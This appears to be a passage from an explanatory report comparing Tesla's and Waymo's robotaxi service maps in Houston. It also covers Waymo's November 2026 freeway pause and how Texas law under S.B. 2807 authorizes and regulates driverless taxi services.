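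This would explain why McKanna found Houston's map worse than others, but the explanation is an inference from how the companies expand. Neither company has published a list of streets it was not ready to serve when it drew its boundary.

Waymo's preparation also has limits. ABC13 has published video of a Waymo trying to enter a carpool lane the wrong way. Axios reported that the company recalled its US fleet over a software problem after one of its cars drove into floodwater in San Antonio. A map made months ago doesn't show new floods or roadworks, so Waymo must also sometimes keep its cars away from streets inside its published area.

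### The pause in Waymo's freeway rides

In November 2026, Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides throughout the United States because of incidents in California. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active road closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, calling its driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order became public on 17 November.

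California's order did not apply in other states, but Waymo paused freeway rides there too. It had already paused them in May because of the same problem with construction zones. In June it told federal regulators that its cars had driven into closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times, and it resumed the rides later in the year.

Waymo's November freeway pause was still in force on 20 November, when Anderson (2026) reported it in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*. Rides on ordinary streets continue. Before it resumes freeway rides, Waymo must convince the California agency that its cars reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and the agency has set no timetable for its review.

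Waymo's freeway pause did not affect riders in Houston, because they had never had freeway rides. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five places where Waymo had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

The pause may, however, delay freeway rides in Houston. In August, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that driverless tests on Dallas freeways would begin soon and called them "the final step" before public rides on those routes. During the pause, Waymo has continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. The driverless tests in Dallas are therefore probably on hold, and Houston is unlikely to get freeway rides before Waymo can resume them.

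Neither company seems to offer freeway rides in Houston now, since Tesla's cars probably avoid freeways too. The restriction affects Tesla's riders more because its map is so long. If Waymo's 49 square miles formed a circle, it would be about 8 miles across, and driving that distance at 20 mph would take 24 minutes. The trip from Tesla's original suburban zone to downtown takes about 42 minutes at that speed.

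In Phoenix, the pause could roughly triple the time of a trip that had been mostly on freeways, without any change to Waymo's map.

### Area, cars and waits side by side

The table compares what a rider in Houston would want to know about each service.

| | Tesla Robotaxi | Waymo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Service area | About 254 square miles | About 49 square miles |
| Cars in Houston | 34 on 26 October, by Robotaxi Tracker's count | Unknown; a couple dozen in February |
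| Served share | Unknown; below 100% at the time of McKanna's test | Unknown |
| Freeway rides | Probably none | None |
| Typical wait | Unknown since the expansion | Unknown |

People probably rank the two companies by service area because it is the only number available for both. Anyone with a map can measure it in a few minutes, but measuring wait times or the share of locations served takes weeks of checks or hundreds of test pins.

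Which service is better depends on where the rider is, so comparing the areas of the two maps doesn't settle the question. Someone in Jersey Village can use Tesla but not Waymo, so Tesla's larger map helps that person even if the wait is 20 minutes. Someone downtown can open either app, but for a short trip there, Waymo looks like the safer choice on current evidence because it has served downtown since February and its cars are probably closer together.

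Austin was an even clearer example in April 2026. Tesla's service area there was about 70% larger than Waymo's, which covered a little more than 140 square miles, but only about a dozen of Tesla's cars were fully driverless, according to Axios. Comparing the two areas would have been almost no help to someone who wanted a ride without a safety monitor.

### How far the evidence supports McKanna's ranking

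McKanna's general point, that cars don't go everywhere inside an operator's map, is almost certainly true. Waymo tells its riders to expect some walking, and even Uber's human drivers can't pick people up everywhere.

The evidence for his claim that Houston's map is the worst is much weaker. The video shows the app refusing one pin, but a determined tester could find a refusal even on a very good map. If an app accepts 98% of places, someone who tries 50 random pins has a 64% chance of at least one refusal. McKanna may have found many more than one, and Lambert presents his judgment as the result of trying the service in person, but he has not published a count for Houston or any other city.

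There are still reasons to take him seriously. He has used several companies' cars, and the app refused the pickup in the center of the city, where operators would normally most want to offer rides. Tesla's expansion also made gaps more likely because it opened about 229 square miles in a day, whereas Waymo's one expansion in Houston added about 25.

Houston's map may not be Tesla's worst. The Reuters reporter's three long walks in downtown Dallas are stronger published evidence that a district is closed to Robotaxis than one pin the app refused in Houston. McKanna could have seen the Dallas map and still judged Houston's worse, but his post doesn't compare the two.

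In Houston, at least downtown, the gap between the area shown on the map and the area actually served is probably larger for Tesla than for Waymo. It is unknown whether Tesla's gap is larger than every other operator's, because no figures are available from other cities on how much of the mapped area operators serve.

A tester could check the first part directly by trying the same 200 random pins in both apps, all within the area where the two Houston maps overlap, and counting a refusal or a walk of more than three minutes as a failure. Only pins where one app succeeds and the other fails help to rank the maps. Suppose there were 30 such pins, and Tesla's app failed on 25 of them. If the two maps were equally good, a result at least that bad for Tesla would happen by chance only about once in 6,000 tests. If there were only six such pins and Tesla's app failed on five, the chance would be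 11%, and the tester would need to try more pins.

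## What Texas requires of a driverless taxi service

Riders would have to run that test themselves, because no Texas agency checks a robotaxi company's map. The state requires a company that sells driverless rides to get two permissions, one for the cars and one for the ride-hailing business, but neither depends on which streets the company serves.

### Authorization for the cars

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, which took effect on 1 September 2025, requires anyone who carries passengers or goods commercially on Texas roads in an automated vehicle without a human driver to have an authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV). "Automated" means Level 4 or 5 on a standard engineering scale. At those levels the car does all the driving and doesn't need a person to take over, though a Level 4 car can do this only within its operational design domain, the conditions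 it is designed to drive in. According to TxDMV, people who use such a car privately need no authorization.

A company can't avoid the requirement by having staff drive the cars remotely, as Tesla's staff sometimes do, because the law defines a human driver as a person in the vehicle. When the City of Austin asked about remote operators, TxDMV replied in *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025) that they do not fit the definition.

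The state's detailed rules came into force on 27 February 2026, and companies had 90 days, until 28 May, to get the authorization. TxDMV's *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026) invited applications on 21 April, three days after Tesla opened in Houston. Tesla received its authorization on 14 May, according to the copy of its state record in Platform Aeronaut's *Tesla Robotaxi* (2026). The Houston service therefore ran legally without one for almost four weeks. Under the older rules, as Insurance Journal summarized them, self-driving cars needed only cameras, insurance and the ability to follow traffic laws.

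An applicant gives its name and contact details, along with the identification number, year, make and model of each car. It also has to state that every car:

- can obey Texas traffic and vehicle laws;
- has a recording device;
- has a driving system that complies with federal law, including safety standards;
- can bring itself to a stable stop if that system fails;
- has a Texas title and registration;
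- has the required insurance.

The applicant must also certify that the Texas Department of Public Safety has a plan for police, fire and ambulance crews. The plan explains how to reach the company's support staff, how to tell whether the car is driving itself, and how to tow it safely. Tesla's plan for first responders, dated 27 April, appears to be this document.

The law does not require a driving test or an inspection. TxDMV must approve any complete application. There is no fee, and the authorization does not expire. A company that operates without authorization commits a misdemeanor, and each day is a separate offense.

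The system therefore depends heavily on what companies say about their own cars. The Next Web's *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026) notes that Tesla certified its cars as Level 4 after classifying them as Level 2, which requires constant human supervision. The two classifications may refer to different software. In an email that Bloomberg obtained and Insurance Journal described, Tesla's senior regulatory counsel, Casey Blaine, told California regulators that the cars there, unlike those in Texas, use software that needs a human monitor. Texas did not test that difference before approving the cars.

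### When the state can withdraw permission

State and local police enforce traffic law against driverless cars, and any ticket goes to the company. After a Robotaxi ride in 2026, the investor Cathie Wood said that Tesla had received a $75 ticket.

TxDMV can suspend, revoke or restrict an authorization if a car is not in safe operational condition and endangers the public. Under the law, a car endangers the public only if its operation has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. TxDMV says it is unlikely to act below that threshold, so a refused pickup or a 70-minute detour would not normally qualify.

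Even in a serious case, the department has to begin with a notice that sets out its evidence and gives the company a reasonable time to fix the problem. If the company fixes it and certifies how, the case ends there. Otherwise TxDMV issues a decision, and the company has 10 days to request a review. The penalty starts only when the decision becomes final. The company can then ask for a hearing before a separate state office, and if that office doesn't hold it within 60 days of the final decision, the company automatically gets its permission back. (TxDMV's web page counts the 60 days from the department's request for the hearing, but the statute counts from the decision.)

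TxDMV may immediately suspend a company's authorization if the company misses a paperwork deadline. Companies have 30 days to report a material change in their information and five days to answer a request for updated documents. When the City of Dallas asked for a way to stop unsafe operators quickly, TxDMV said it can request these documents when it suspects a safety problem. But a company that answers on time can keep operating while the slower procedure runs.

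In November, California's regulator restricted Waymo's permit six days after the first of the freeway incidents there. Texas would first have given Waymo a chance to correct the fault.

The public can report dangerous driving through an online page that TxDMV announced in *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). Tesla's state record showed no closed complaints on 1 September, according to Platform Aeronaut, but that count excludes any complaints that were still open.

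### The ride-hailing permit

Tesla also needs a permit as a "transportation network company", the Texas legal term for app-based services such as Uber and Lyft. S.B. 2807 extended the rules for those companies to driverless cars from September 2025. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation granted Tesla Robotaxi LLC the permit in August 2025. *Tesla secures rideshare licence in Texas for robotaxi service* (Gullapalli, 2025) reported that it was valid until 6 August 2026. There seems to be no coverage of a renewal, but Tesla probably renewed, because it kept selling rides after that date and doing so is legal only with a current permit.

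The rules are in *Transportation Network and Delivery Network Companies*, a chapter of the Texas Occupations Code. Before a passenger gets in, the company must disclose its rates and how it calculates fares, offer a fare estimate, and identify the car. It doesn't have to estimate how long the trip will take. Afterward, it must send a receipt with the origin, destination, total time and distance, which would give a rider proof of a long detour.

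The rule closest to a duty to serve is a ban on discrimination. A company must adopt a policy that forbids drivers from discriminating on the basis of a passenger's "location or destination", as well as race, sex, disability and other characteristics. The chapter treats a driverless car as a "driver" unless a provision could reasonably apply only to a human. A rider could therefore argue that an app discriminates by location when it refuses every pickup on a street.

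That argument looks weak. The rule covers how drivers treat passengers, whereas Tesla's app applies limits that the company set for the whole service. The same chapter lets a company treat its drivers as independent contractors only if, among other conditions, it does not limit the territory where they work. Lawmakers evidently expected some companies to set such limits, and they did not ban them. Under the chapter, ride-hailing companies are also not common carriers, which are transport businesses that traditionally have to accept any customer they can reasonably serve. No court or agency appears to have applied the discrimination rule to an area that a robotaxi service does not cover.

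### What Houston can control

Houston cannot license robotaxis, limit their number or decide which streets they serve. S.B. 2807 bars cities from regulating the operation of automated vehicles, and the ride-hailing chapter bars them from imposing "operational or entry requirements". The city already lacked these powers when Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, was preparing to launch there. Houston Public Media's *A 2017 Texas law prohibits Houston officials from regulating driverless vehicles* quotes Jesse Bounds, an official in the mayor's office, saying the city had "no regulatory authority over autonomous vehicles".

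The city may not hear of a new service in advance. Axios' *Waymo begins testing robotaxis in Houston* (2025) reports that Waymo had not notified Mayor John Whitmire's office of its plans. City departments and emergency crews had attended briefings on how to deal with self-driving cars, and a spokesperson said the mayor would "continue to monitor the situation". Houston had some reason for concern, since Cruise's cars had been in at least three collisions during their brief time there.

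Houston can still make traffic rules, as long as they apply to ride-hailing cars in the same way as to other vehicles. The city could ban all cars from stopping along a block of Main Street, for example, but it couldn't ban only Robotaxis or order Tesla to pick people up there.

Airports are an exception, because their owners may regulate ride-hailing trips to and from them. The City of Houston owns both Bush Intercontinental and Hobby, so it could regulate Tesla's trips if the company extended its service to either. The city can also sign agreements with ride-hailing companies for large events, as long as it offers them comparable terms and doesn't exclude any company with a permit. Such an agreement could set pickup locations after a stadium concert, but Tesla would have to consent to it.

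### Whether anyone approves the map

None of these rules requires an operator to get its service area approved, publish an accurate map or serve every point inside the area. S.B. 2807 defines the operational design domain, including its geographical limits, but companies don't have to file theirs. Austin asked TxDMV to make companies report major changes to their domains. TxDMV replied that it had no authority to do so, because the legislature had not included the domain in the information companies must provide.

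The table applies the reporting rules to some changes Tesla might make in Houston.

| Change | Does Tesla have to tell TxDMV? |
| --- | --- |
| Adding one car to its authorization | Yes, within 30 days |
| Changing the company's contact details | Yes, within 30 days |
| Enlarging the service area tenfold | Only if this affects the statements it certified or its plan for first responders |
| Refusing pickups in part of downtown | Only if this affects the statements it certified or its plan for first responders |

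Tesla therefore has to report every Model Y it adds, but it probably didn't have to report the 229 square miles it added in October.

Tesla's state authorization covers streets throughout Texas, so it does not prevent the company from serving downtown Houston either. Insurance Journal reports that Musk has blamed state and federal regulators for Robotaxi's slow growth, but regulation would not explain the refused pickup unless stopping there would have broken an ordinary traffic rule.

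Texas publishes each company's authorization, the number and models of its cars, and closed complaints. On 17 November, Tesla had 1,507 cars on the register and Waymo had 1,321, according to IT之家. Houston residents can look up how many cars Tesla may use in Texas, but not how many it uses in their city.

Residents would probably have trouble learning more through a public-records request. In Texas, information that ride-hailing companies give to public bodies is exempt from the state's disclosure law. If Tesla privately gave Houston a list of the streets its cars avoid, the city would probably have to keep it confidential.

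Nevada regulates where driverless taxis operate more closely than Texas does. In August 2026, the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) allowed Tesla, Waymo and a third company, Aviari, to carry paying passengers in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, subject to an approved operational design domain, which lets regulators hold a company to agreed roads and conditions. But permission to use a road doesn't oblige a company to accept pickups on it, so a Las Vegas service map could have the same kind of gaps as Houston's.

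### The arguments over local rules and disclosure

Supporters of light regulation in Texas mostly object to having many regulators. Collin Moffett, a transportation planner for the Dallas–Fort Worth region, told The Texas Tribune before S.B. 2807 passed that different rules in every city could create serious obstacles for the industry. He said a consistent state policy "accelerates the development of this technology". May Mobility, a self-driving vehicle company, later asked TxDMV to declare the department's rules primary so that other agencies would be less likely to add conflicting requirements.

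The same argument applies to service maps, though neither was discussing them. Tesla's Houston area crosses city limits, and if Houston, Bellaire and Jersey Village each had to approve their part of the boundary, the October expansion could have taken months. A company might also need to close a street to its cars for safety reasons without waiting for approval.

Texas cities have made the best-documented case for disclosure in the state. In comments on the draft rules, Austin recommended that TxDMV specify what companies must report to local governments, such as routes, operational design domains, fleet sizes and local vehicle counts. Dallas wanted companies to submit their crash histories and the state to publish information about approved operators. TxDMV turned down these requests mainly because it lacked the legal authority, so it did not decide whether the information would be useful.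 Austin did win one change to the final rule, which explicitly lists adding a vehicle as a material change that companies must report. This helps keep the public fleet counts current.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Requiring companies statewide to disclose where their cars accept pickups would give cities and riders much of the information they lack, without creating the patchwork of rules that Moffett and May Mobility feared. This would almost certainly need a new law, because TxDMV has said it can't demand the operational design domain, and S.B. 2807 bars state agencies from imposing rules that discriminate against driverless vehicles.

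Lawmakers would also have to specify what companies must disclose. Tesla's plan for first responders describes its operational design domain as all public roads. If a new law required only a description of that domain, Tesla could reuse that description for Houston without naming any street where its app refuses pickups. A requirement to list areas closed to pickups for more than, say, a week would be much more useful to riders.
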